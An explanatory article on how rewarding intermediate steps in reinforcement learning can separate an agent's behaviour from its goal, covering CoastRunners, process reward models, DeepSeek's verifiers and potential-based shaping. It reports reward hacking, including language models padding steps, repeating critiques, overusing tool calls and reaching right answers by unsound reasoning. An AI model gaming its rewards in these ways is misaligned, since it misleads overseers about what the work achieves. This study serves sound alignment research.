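# How rewarding intermediate steps can separate an agent's behaviour from the final goal

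## Step rewards, final rewards and how they come apart

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Often the result people care about comes only after hundreds or thousands of actions, so designers also reward intermediate steps, such as passing a checkpoint, opening the right web page or writing a correct line of algebra. The agent can then learn to collect these step rewards while its chance of reaching the final result stays the same or falls.

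OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes the standard example, an agent trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the goal of the game to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route and earn nothing directly for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect racing. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without needing to finish the course.

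In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) interpret the targets as a badly designed shaping reward, which is a reward for intermediate steps meant to make the final goal easier to learn. They attribute this kind of behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. That seems right for the boat, because the algorithm raised the score as it was designed to do.

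### The basic terms

A *state* is the situation the agent is in at a given moment. For the boat, it includes the positions of the boat and the targets. For a language model solving a problem, it is the problem plus everything the model has written so far. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing its next action in each state, and training changes that rule. A language model's actions are tokens, the words and word fragments it produces one at a time, though it is often more convenient to treat a whole line of reasoning or tool call as one step.

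The *return* from some point in an attempt is the sum of the rewards from there to the end. Later rewards may count for less, by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates that, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Discounting therefore favours speed, but it doesn't by itself favour finishing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one circuit of the lagoon takes 20 steps and gives 3 points at its end. Circling forever then has a return of about 13.5. A finish line 20 steps away would have to give more than 16.5 points to be the better choice, about five and a half times the reward for a circuit. Without discounting or a time limit, no finite final reward would be enough.

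The value of a state, V(s), is the average return the policy gets from that state onward. Q(s, a) is the average return if the agent first takes action a in that state and then follows its policy. The *advantage* of the action is the difference, Q(s, a) − V(s). For example, a model might be scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it solves a problem 40 percent of the time from its current line, and 70 percent of the time once it has written a particular next line, then that next line has an advantage of 0.3.

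The training algorithm has to estimate these advantages from finished attempts. Deciding how much each step contributed to the final result is the problem of *credit assignment*. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) counts 56 methods for doing this with language models, all from January 2024 to July 2026.

### Why a reward at the end is hard to learn from

Much current training of reasoning models uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the basic version, every token in an attempt gets the result as its advantage, so training makes tokens from above-average attempts more likely and tokens from below-average ones less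 likely.

If one of four attempts is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5, so GRPO gives the right attempt an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one −0.5. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the algorithm learns nothing from the problem. *RePO* (2025) describes this as a known weakness of GRPO on problems that are much too hard or much too easy. A policy that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will fail all 8 attempts 92 percent of the time. Even with 64 attempts per question, the number used in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, just over half of the groups would contain no success.

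*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) isolates the effect in a small experiment. The model had to produce a short sequence and got a reward only if the entire sequence was correct. Without the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, GRPO still got 66.6 percent of sequences wrong at length 7 and learned nothing useful beyond length 8. That penalty matters a good deal here, so the figures describe a stripped-down GRPO on a toy task, not a full training run.

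When an attempt does succeed, there is also the problem of spreading a single reward over everything the agent did. According to Zhang, a typical reasoning attempt takes from 500 tokens for school arithmetic to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Agents that use tools often run for 10 to 100 turns or more, and in one software-engineering set-up they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and then takes dozens of sensible steps, GRPO penalises every step equally.

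### Rewards for outcomes, steps and milestones

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result. A *step reward*, which the literature usually calls a process reward, is a payment for one intermediate step, whatever its source. Here is a short attempt at solving 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5, with a grader paying 1 for each line that follows correctly from the one before:

| Line | Step reward |
|---|---|
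| 3x − 6 = 2x + 5 | 1 |
| x − 6 = 5 | 1 |
| x = −1 | 0 |

The right answer is 11, so the outcome reward for the whole attempt is 0. Under plain GRPO, any penalty for the mistake in the last line also applies to the two correct lines. The step rewards total 2 and show which line is wrong, which is their appeal.

Either sort of reward can come from a fixed rule or a trained model. A *verifiable reward* is an outcome reward computed by a fixed check, such as comparing the answer with 11 or running a program against its tests. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) is a trained model that reads the complete solution and estimates the probability that its answer is right. A *process reward model* (PRM) is a trained model that scores each step after reading the problem, the earlier steps and the step itself. On the attempt above, a good ORM might return 0.05, and a good PRM might return 0.98, 0.97 and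 0.04. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, find that PRMs are often better for choosing among finished solutions or steering a search, but that their advantage is much less clear when their scores are used as the training reward.

Agents that act in an environment often get *milestone rewards*, which are step rewards for reaching a named intermediate state. The scheme in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) cuts each attempt into segments at the milestones. An action at time t in a segment that reaches its milestone at time t_k receives R·γ^(t_k − t), where R is the milestone's reward and γ is below 1. Actions after the last completed milestone receive 0. With γ = 0.9, the action that reaches the milestone earns R and the action three steps earlier earns 0.73R. An agent that gets halfway through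 a task and then fails still receives rewards to learn from, whether or not reaching the halfway point helped it towards the final goal.

### What counts as decoupling

Let S(π) be the step reward that a policy π collects per attempt, on average, and P(π) the probability that it reaches the final goal, both over the same set of problems. Training has *decoupled* the two between an earlier policy π₁ and a later policy π₂ if

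S(π₂) > S(π₁) and P(π₂) ≤ P(π₁).

The definition compares policies, not individual attempts, so the algebra attempt above is not evidence of decoupling, even though it earned 2 points for a wrong answer. A learner makes attempts like that all the time, and they do no harm as long as its success rate rises with its step reward.

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a language model to edit film trailers over many turns, in which the agent inspects footage, calls tools and finally commits an edit. One AI model judged every turn to produce the step reward. Automatic checks and a different AI judge scored the committed edit from 0 to 1, so the average of this outcome score stands in for P. After update 30 of 50, the step reward kept rising while the outcome score fell. By the end, the step-rewarded agent ran out of budget before finishing in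 44.1 percent of test attempts, compared with 0.3 percent for an agent they trained on outcomes alone. The step-rewarded agent made about 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 for the other.

The step-rewarded agent still finished at 0.334, above the untrained model's 0.284 but well below the 0.413 achieved with outcome rewards alone. When Zhao and colleagues faded the step reward out between updates 20 and 30, the agent reached 0.447, the best result of all. So the agent did learn something from the step scores early on, and the decoupling happened later in training.

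*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same pattern in a model that earned step reward for writing critiques similar to human ones. Late in training, the model wrote identical critiques over and over, and its step reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

When an agent simply fails to learn, S stays flat as well, and anyone watching the training reward can see that something is wrong. Under decoupling, the training reward keeps improving. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run in which a reward with separate terms for correctness and for good behaviours was still rising at step 1302 while accuracy was falling. The fall was visible only on problems held out of training.

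*Reward hacking* is the wider term for scoring highly on the training reward without doing what it was meant to measure. It can happen without step rewards, when the reward describes the intended final result poorly. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was meant to put a red block on top of a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. The boat's behaviour is clearly reward hacking. It is harder to say whether it is also decoupling in the exact sense, because OpenAI's post describes the agent's final behaviour but not how often earlier versions of it finished the race.

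There is a formal reason to expect step rewards to conflict with the final goal in general. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* defines two reward functions as unhackable if raising the expected value of one can never lower the expected value of the other. Over the set of all policies that choose actions with some randomness, this holds only if one of the two is constant or both rank every policy the same way. The second exception is useful because potential-based shaping, a way of constructing step rewards, provably leaves the ranking of policies by the original goal unchanged.

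### Where the gap comes from

Step rewards can come apart from results for at least three reasons, and they call for different repairs.

Sometimes each step's score is fair but adding the scores up causes the problem, as with the boat's targets. If each target had given points only once, the boat could have scored only three hits in the lagoon. In the algebra problem, swapping the two sides of an equation is a correct step, and so is swapping them back. Adding ten such lines to the wrong solution above raises its total from 2 to 12, while a correct three-line solution gets only 3. Averaging the scores only partly helps, because padding still raises the wrong solution's average from 0.67 to 0.92, though this stays below the correct solution's 1. Language models do learn to exploit the way scores are combined. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the number of steps rose steadily under a reward that gave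 40 percent of its weight to the average step score, and solutions shrank to a single step under another rule.

A scorer can also accurately measure the wrong property. Liu and colleagues point out that some PRMs learn from labels for whether a step is correct and others from estimates of how likely the step is to lead to a right answer, and that a correct step need not make a right answer more likely. Distance to the goal has a similar flaw as a measure of progress. *MileGPO* (2026) notes that two states equally far from the goal can differ substantially in how often the agent reaches it from each.

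The scorer can also be wrong. A PRM is itself a trained model and can be "biased, miscalibrated, and susceptible to reward hacking" (*VeriGate*, 2026). Training makes these errors more harmful than their rate would suggest, because the policy shifts towards whatever the scorer overrates. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) judges step-level signals to be noisier than outcome-level ones, and easier to exploit with wordy, empty steps. A better PRM would reduce these errors but would not fix the problem in the boat example.

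Real cases can be hard to classify. In the trailer-editing experiment, the judge favoured looking at footage and thinking. Each further look may well have been sensible on its own, in which case a flawless judge would have led the agent to the same behaviour. Or the judge may have overrated calls that were plainly redundant. Zhao and colleagues offer the overuse of good habits as one possible interpretation, but their measurements don't rule out errors by the judge.

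## Judging the steps or judging the answer

Apart from faster learning, one reason to reward steps is that a language model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning. *Outcome supervision*, which judges only the final result, rewards that answer as much as one reached by sound reasoning. Researchers turned to *process supervision*, which judges each step, partly to fix this.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. It measured *final-answer error*, the share of problems the model got wrong, and *reasoning error*, the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step. In one example, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days.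 The model correctly worked out 6 masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and answered 12. The answer is right, so the mistake counts only towards reasoning error.

All the solvers in the table started from the same 70-billion-parameter model. Some learned by imitating the dataset's human-written solutions, which is a form of process supervision because it trains the model on every step. Others learned from those of their own solutions that had right answers. At test time each solver wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

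| How the solver learned | Selection among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Keeping right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Keeping right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
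| Imitation, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

When final answers were chosen by majority vote, learning from right answers produced nearly the same final-answer error as imitating people, but much more reasoning error, at 19.8 percent. The size of that gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8 percent falls to 7.9 if both raters must see a mistake and rises to 31.7 if one is enough.

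The ORM reduced reasoning error surprisingly well, given that it had learned only from whether answers were right. Its scores matched human judgements of the steps 85 percent of the time, but matched the correctness of the final answer only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They warn that the result may not hold outside simple mathematics, because in simple mathematics a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

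The last row of the table is an early case of training a solver on step scores. At each step the solver proposed 96 possible next lines, and the highest-scoring one became part of the solution. The solver then learned to imitate the resulting solutions. There was no sign of decoupling, but this set-up was unlikely to reveal it, because the researchers ran five rounds of training and kept the round with the lowest final-answer error on the test problems. They would have discarded a later round in which the PRM's scores kept rising while the answers got worse.

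The step scores also didn't improve accuracy much. When each solver wrote one solution, always taking the most likely next token, the PRM-trained solver got 34.4 percent of problems wrong. Training the same imitator on right answers gave an error rate of 35.0 percent, and training it on ORM scores gave 31.2 percent.

### Choosing among finished solutions

The best-known result in favour of process supervision came about six months later, on the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built their models on GPT-4 and paid people to judge solutions line by line. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. For most solutions, the labellers stopped at the first mistake.

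They tested their reward models by *best-of-N selection*. A solver writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model ranks them, and only the top solution's final answer counts. The PRM scores each solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step is correct. In the earlier algebra example, the estimates of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.04 multiply to about 0.04, so one bad step is enough to give a solution a low score.

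With this method, the PRM chose a correct solution for 78.2 percent of 500 held-out MATH problems, well ahead of the ORM and a majority vote. On recent school and competition exams, choosing from 100 solutions per problem, the PRM was right 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for the ORM and 61.3 percent for the majority vote.

The two large reward models had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller, better-controlled comparison. They used the large PRM in place of human labellers and trained all the small reward models on the same solutions. Process supervision still gave better results, but the ORM improved when they used the large PRM, instead of an answer check, to label solutions as correct. Some of an ordinary ORM's weakness therefore comes from learning that badly reasoned solutions with right answers are good.

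OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* suggested that process supervision might prove "both more performant and more aligned than outcome supervision" if the results extended beyond mathematics. But Lightman and colleagues kept the solver fixed rather than training it on the process reward model's scores, and explicitly left reinforcement learning for later work.

### Two sources of step labels

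Human labellers can say what is wrong with a step, but they are slow and expensive, and the instructions they follow determine what the PRM learns. In PRM800K, labellers marked a step *negative* if it was wrong or unreasonable, *neutral* if it was correct and reasonable, and *positive* if it also moved the solution forward.

In an early phase of the project, labellers chose among several possible next steps, and the solution continued from a positive step or, if there was none, a neutral one. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made hardly any progress. Yet counting neutral steps as positive turned out to be the best way to rank finished solutions, even though it discards the information about progress. This loss matters little in best-of-N selection, because a solution that makes no progress will usually lose to one that does. It could matter a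 lot in training, because a solver could earn high scores from correct steps that make no progress.

The alternative is to estimate a step's quality from what happens afterwards. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li, Shao and colleagues (2023) had a language model finish each partial solution eight times and checked the answers. If three of the eight continuations reach the correct answer, the step's *soft* label is 3/8. Its *hard* label is 1, because at least one continuation succeeded. They used hard labels to train their PRM. The method needs problems with known answers but no human labellers, and it produced about four times as much data as PRM800K.

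To check the labels, the researchers judged 160 steps by hand. With four continuations per step, the hard labels matched their judgments 86 percent of the time, but agreement fell with more continuations. A hard label marks a step as good if any continuation reaches the right answer, so adding continuations makes a wrong step more likely to be labelled good. If the model reaches the right answer from a wrong step in one continuation out of ten, that step will get a good label 34 percent of the time with four continuations and 57 percent of the time with eight. Soft labels don't have this problem, although PRMs trained on them performed about the same as those trained on hard labels.

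Human labels and continuation labels measure different things, but both depend on which model wrote the solutions. In the *Math-Shepherd* experiments, a PRM trained on continuation labels beat one trained on the human-labelled PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to their larger dataset and partly to PRM800K's use of GPT-4 solutions, which differ from those of the smaller open models they tested.

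### Why a good selector can be a poor training reward

That dependence largely explains why success at choosing solutions doesn't carry over to training. Best-of-N selection doesn't change the solver, so its solutions still resemble those the reward model learned from. An error in the reward model matters only if the pool contains a solution that the model badly overrates. Training the solver on the scores makes such solutions more common. It can also lead the solver to write solutions unlike any in the labelled data, for which the scores are less reliable.

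As a made-up example, suppose a solver writes a worthless solution that gets a perfect score once in 10,000 attempts. With 100 solutions per problem, best-of-N selection would encounter such a solution on about 1 percent of problems. If each training update raised the odds of writing one by a fifth, these solutions would make up nearly half of all attempts after 50 updates.

Lightman and colleagues did look for errors of this sort. They mostly showed labellers wrong solutions that the current PRM rated highly, and estimated that choosing solutions this way made labelling 2.6 times as efficient. But their solver was fixed, so this method could only reveal mistakes it already made, while a solver in training can start making new ones.

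The way step scores combine also matters. Adding a step can never raise a product of probabilities, but it can easily raise a sum of step rewards. A PRM that is hard to exploit when its scores are multiplied to select an answer can therefore be easy to exploit when they are summed as a reward.

Training on step scores can still work. Wang and colleagues trained two solvers on their PRM's scores with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that GRPO simplifies. The accuracy of the stronger solver, Mistral-7B, rose from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on GSM8K and from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on MATH. Training it on ORM scores instead gave 81.8 and 31.3 percent. This is a real advantage for step scores, but the ORM is also a trained model, so the comparison leaves open whether step scores would have beaten a simple check of the answer.

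The same experiment also shows how a reward model loses its usefulness as the solver changes. Before PPO, choosing answers with the PRM got 37.3 percent of the 500 MATH problems right, and a majority vote got 35.1 percent. After PPO, the PRM got 41.1 percent and the vote 42.3, so it was better to ignore the PRM. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward model was too weak for the improved solver. This fits the results better than the idea that the solver had learned to fool the PRM, because the ORM, which had played no part in training this solver, also went from 1.3 points above the vote to 1.0 below.

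### Right answers from unsound steps

An exact check of the answer avoids these problems with trained scorers, but it can't detect bad reasoning. Yuan, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied what gets past it. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on final answers alone and then looked for *false positives*, solutions with a right answer and unsound reasoning. Four annotators helped to sort them into six types:

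| Type | What goes wrong | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests a few values and declares a general rule | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Jumps to the right result after steps that don't support it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
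| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

These flaws vary a good deal in seriousness. A teacher might take off a point for forgetting to rule out zero, but a miracle step suggests that the written reasoning had little to do with the answer.

To find out where miracle steps come from, Yuan and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 33 to 73 percent of problems, depending on the benchmark. By comparison, 64 random guesses would include the correct answer about 6 percent of the time on one of the benchmarks, the 2024 AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The model's 64 answers included the correct one for 83 percent of problems with miracle steps and 63 percent of those with other false positives. The researchers think the model memorised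 many of the answers before reinforcement learning began, though they acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation.

Stronger models did this too. Yuan and colleagues assembled 32 questions on which every right answer from their small model had been a false positive. On these questions, GPT-5's solutions were unsound in 4 out of 29 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 8 out of 27, Claude Sonnet 4's in 11 out of 26 and o4-mini's in 12 out of 25. They chose the questions to catch this failure, so ordinary rates are probably lower. Newer models have since replaced all four.

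They addressed this by rewarding the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, with points for things like checking a condition or justifying a conclusion. A second small model learned to mark solutions from 0 to 10 against the rubric, and its marks replaced the answer check as the training reward. Unlike a PRM, it gives one mark for the whole solution, so a solver can't increase its reward simply by adding steps.

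After 200 training steps, the rubric-trained solver produced 50 miracle steps, compared with 175 for the solver trained on answers. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Harmless slips rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer and had more steps to get wrong. On the AIME, the share of problems with at least one correct, soundly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7 to 62.6 percent. The rubric-trained solver was also more accurate when only the answer counted.

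The main weakness of the experiment is that Gemini wrote the rubrics, marked the examples that the reward model learned from, and judged the final solutions. Human checks of its final judgements found good agreement and no bias towards the rubric-trained solver, which makes the result more credible. However, 17.6 percent of the solutions to which the reward model gave full marks were still false positives. A longer training run would have given the solver more chance to exploit such errors.

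The comparison shows that outcome rewards leave much more bad reasoning in place than rubric rewards do, but it doesn't establish that they cause it. Uesato and colleagues came closer to testing the causal claim when they further trained the model they had trained by imitation, this time on right answers. Its reasoning error went from 11.4 to 12.1 percent, too small a change to distinguish from noise.

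### What laboratories train on

DeepSeek chose outcome rewards for its influential reasoning model despite the problem of unsound reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists PRMs under "Unsuccessful Attempts" and gives three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. Third, a trained PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates training.

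DeepSeek found process reward models good at reranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefits were small relative to the extra computation they required. This fits the distinction between selecting solutions and training a model. However, DeepSeek published no figures for the comparison and cautioned that its failures didn't prove the method unworkable.

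The stronger evidence was how well the model did without rewards for intermediate steps. DeepSeek rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental version, only for correct answers and for following the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. With a very capable starting model and 16 attempts at each question, rewards were evidently frequent enough to learn from. Smaller models that DeepSeek tried first made no meaningful progress.

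The company objected to trained reward models in general, including ones that judge only outcomes. It still used them to make the finished R1 more helpful and harmless, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use risked reward hacking. It also rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, after the experimental version had mixed English and Chinese. A fixed rule calculated this reward from the proportion of words in the right language. The reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

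The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) shows the same preference for fixed checks. It describes a language model trained with a variant of GRPO. Every problem in the reinforcement learning data had an automatic test of correctness, so the developers didn't need to train a reward model, whose noise, according to the report, could have overwhelmed the useful signal. Research on step-level training continues, for example in *ExpRL* (2026), which rewards partial solutions.

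Fixed checks don't work when the task is to prove something, because there is no final number to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek went back to a trained reward model to grade proofs, months after rejecting such models for ordinary reasoning problems. Its *verifier* reads a complete proof, lists its faults and scores it 1 if it is rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor gaps or 0 if it has a fatal error. It has to examine the steps, but like the rubric model it gives a single score at the end.

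The verifier first learned from experts' scores, so it could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing faults. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. After DeepSeek added the meta-verifier's judgement to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before.

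The solver had to write a proof and then review it. If both were in the required format, its reward was

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (review score).

The review score was high if the solver correctly predicted the verifier's score and accurately described the faults. The solver therefore gained something by admitting that a proof had failed, but much more by fixing it. A solver that wrote a worthless proof and admitted it could earn 0.24, one that claimed the same proof was perfect earned nothing, and one that wrote a sound proof with an accurate review earned 1.

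DeepSeek also dealt with the problem of a reward model falling behind its solver. As the solver improved, DeepSeek trained the verifier on the solver's new proofs. Several independent reviews looked for faults in each proof, and the meta-verifier checked any they reported. In the last two rounds, this process completely replaced human labelling. It takes a great deal of computing, and the need for retraining was one of the reasons DeepSeek had earlier decided against PRMs.

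The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. For these tests it generated and revised many proofs per problem and used its own verification to select among them, so the scores reflect both training and selection. Human experts marked the final proofs. In some of DeepSeek's other comparisons, its verifier did the marking, so a solver that had learned to write flawed proofs the verifier accepted would have scored well.

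## Potential-based shaping: step rewards that leave the goal unchanged

In the 1990s, researchers worked out when step rewards leave the goal unchanged. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

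Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the mistake with a short road on which the agent loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. The agent then earns 2 points for a move forward and loses 1 for a move back, so it gains a point every time it goes forward and back. With no discounting and no time limit, it can collect more points by repeating these moves than by reaching the goal.

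The other standard case is a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball. It learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate, touching it over and over (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*). A designer could try to make the reward for scoring large enough to outweigh all the touches, but *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) warns that this balance is hard to get right.

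In both cases the agent got a reward for arriving and no penalty for leaving, so it could leave and return to get the reward again. The fix is to subtract that reward when the agent leaves.

### A loop with and without a refund

Suppose an agent starts in state A and can only move to B. From B it can go back to A or on to the goal, which gives a reward of 4 and ends the attempt. The discount factor γ is 0.9. One designer adds a bonus of 1 for each move from A to B. Another gives B a potential of 1 and the other states a potential of 0, and adds a reward for each move equal to γ times the potential of the state the agent enters, minus the potential of the state it leaves.

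| | Goal reward only | Bonus of 1 | Potential of 1 at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for A → B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Reward for B → A | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Reward for B → goal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Return from looping forever | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |
| Return from finishing at once | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

With the bonus, each circuit takes two moves and gives a reward of 1, so looping forever has a return of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/0.19 ≈ 5.26. Finishing has a return of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the best policy is never to finish. With the potential, the agent gains 0.9 on arriving at B and loses 1 on the next move, which discounting reduces to 0.9. The gain and loss cancel, so looping has a return of zero, and finishing has the same return as it had without step rewards.

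A smaller bonus would also have worked here, because finishing remains the better choice for any bonus below about 0.84. But that limit would drop to 0.76 if the goal were one move further from B. The designer therefore has to know the environment well to choose a safe bonus, whereas the potential would not need to be adjusted for the longer distance.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. A *potential function* Φ attaches a number to each state, usually a guess at how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the step reward

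F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the original reward R. The theorem states that a policy is optimal for R + F exactly when it is optimal for R. This is true whatever numbers Φ contains, so even a wildly wrong guess leaves the best policies unchanged.

The proof adds up the step rewards over one attempt. For three moves, through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

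The sum adds each intermediate state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves, so these terms cancel. This is called a *telescoping* sum, and after N moves it equals γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the attempt ends in a state with zero potential, the first term is zero. If it never ends, the first term shrinks towards zero, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In both cases, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

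The same sum applies to an agent that starts in state s, takes action a and then follows its policy:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

where Q′ is the value with shaping and Q the value without it. All the actions available in s lose the same amount, so the best one is still the best. The value of the state falls by Φ(s) too, which leaves every advantage unchanged. The line of reasoning with an advantage of 0.3 in the earlier example would keep that advantage under any potential function.

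Klassen's slides derive the result for optimal values another way. The optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to its reward plus the discounted value of the best action that follows. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))],

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q\* − Φ in place of Q\*. So Q\* − Φ gives the optimal values under shaping.

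Potential-based shaping also rules out decoupling as defined at the start. Under shaping, every policy has the same average discounted step reward S, which is −Φ(s₀) averaged over the starting states. If success earns 1 and there is no discounting, the average training reward is the chance of success, P, minus a constant. A shaped agent can still get worse during training, but its training reward will fall when it does.

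The guarantee applies only to the original reward. If the racing boat's original reward is the game's score, staying in the lagoon is still the best policy after shaping. Likewise, if an answer check rewards lucky answers, they are still rewarded after shaping.

### Choosing a potential

Ng and colleagues suggested setting Φ as close as possible to V\*, the value of each state under the best policy. In the loop example, V\*(A) is 3.6 and V\*(B) is 4. Moving from A to B then earns 0.9 × 4 − 3.6 = 0, and moving from B to the goal earns 4 − 4 = 0. Going back from B to A earns 0.9 × 3.6 − 4 = −0.76. The agent no longer has to look ahead, because every best move earns 0 and every mistake immediately earns a negative reward.

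Nobody knows V\* before training, so designers estimate it. One experiment in Klassen's slides used a grid where each move subtracted 1 point and went in the intended direction 80 percent of the time, otherwise in a random direction. An agent ten squares from the goal needs roughly 10/0.8 = 12.5 moves, so the estimate for that state was −12.5. In another grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag, an early example of milestones written as potentials. According to Forbes and colleagues, the shaped agent learned to reach a series of goals faster.

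### Why no other form is always safe

Conversely, if a step reward can't be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any Φ, then for some environment and original reward, adding it makes the best policy one that is worse under the original reward. Ng and colleagues qualify this with "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment, so a bonus that lacks this form can still be harmless in a particular environment. A bonus of 0.5 in the loop example leaves the best policy unchanged, but proving that requires knowing the goal's reward and its distance.

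Parr's notes give the intuition for the case without discounting, where the safe step rewards are those that sum to zero around every closed loop. If a loop had a positive total, the agent could prefer circling it to reaching a goal, as in the bicycle example. A negative total could deter the agent from a route it should take.

Conversely, step rewards that sum to zero around every loop must come from a potential. We can give a starting state potential 0 and define the potential of any other state as the total step reward along a route to it. Any two routes to the same state must have equal totals, because each forms a loop with the same route back, and both loops sum to zero.

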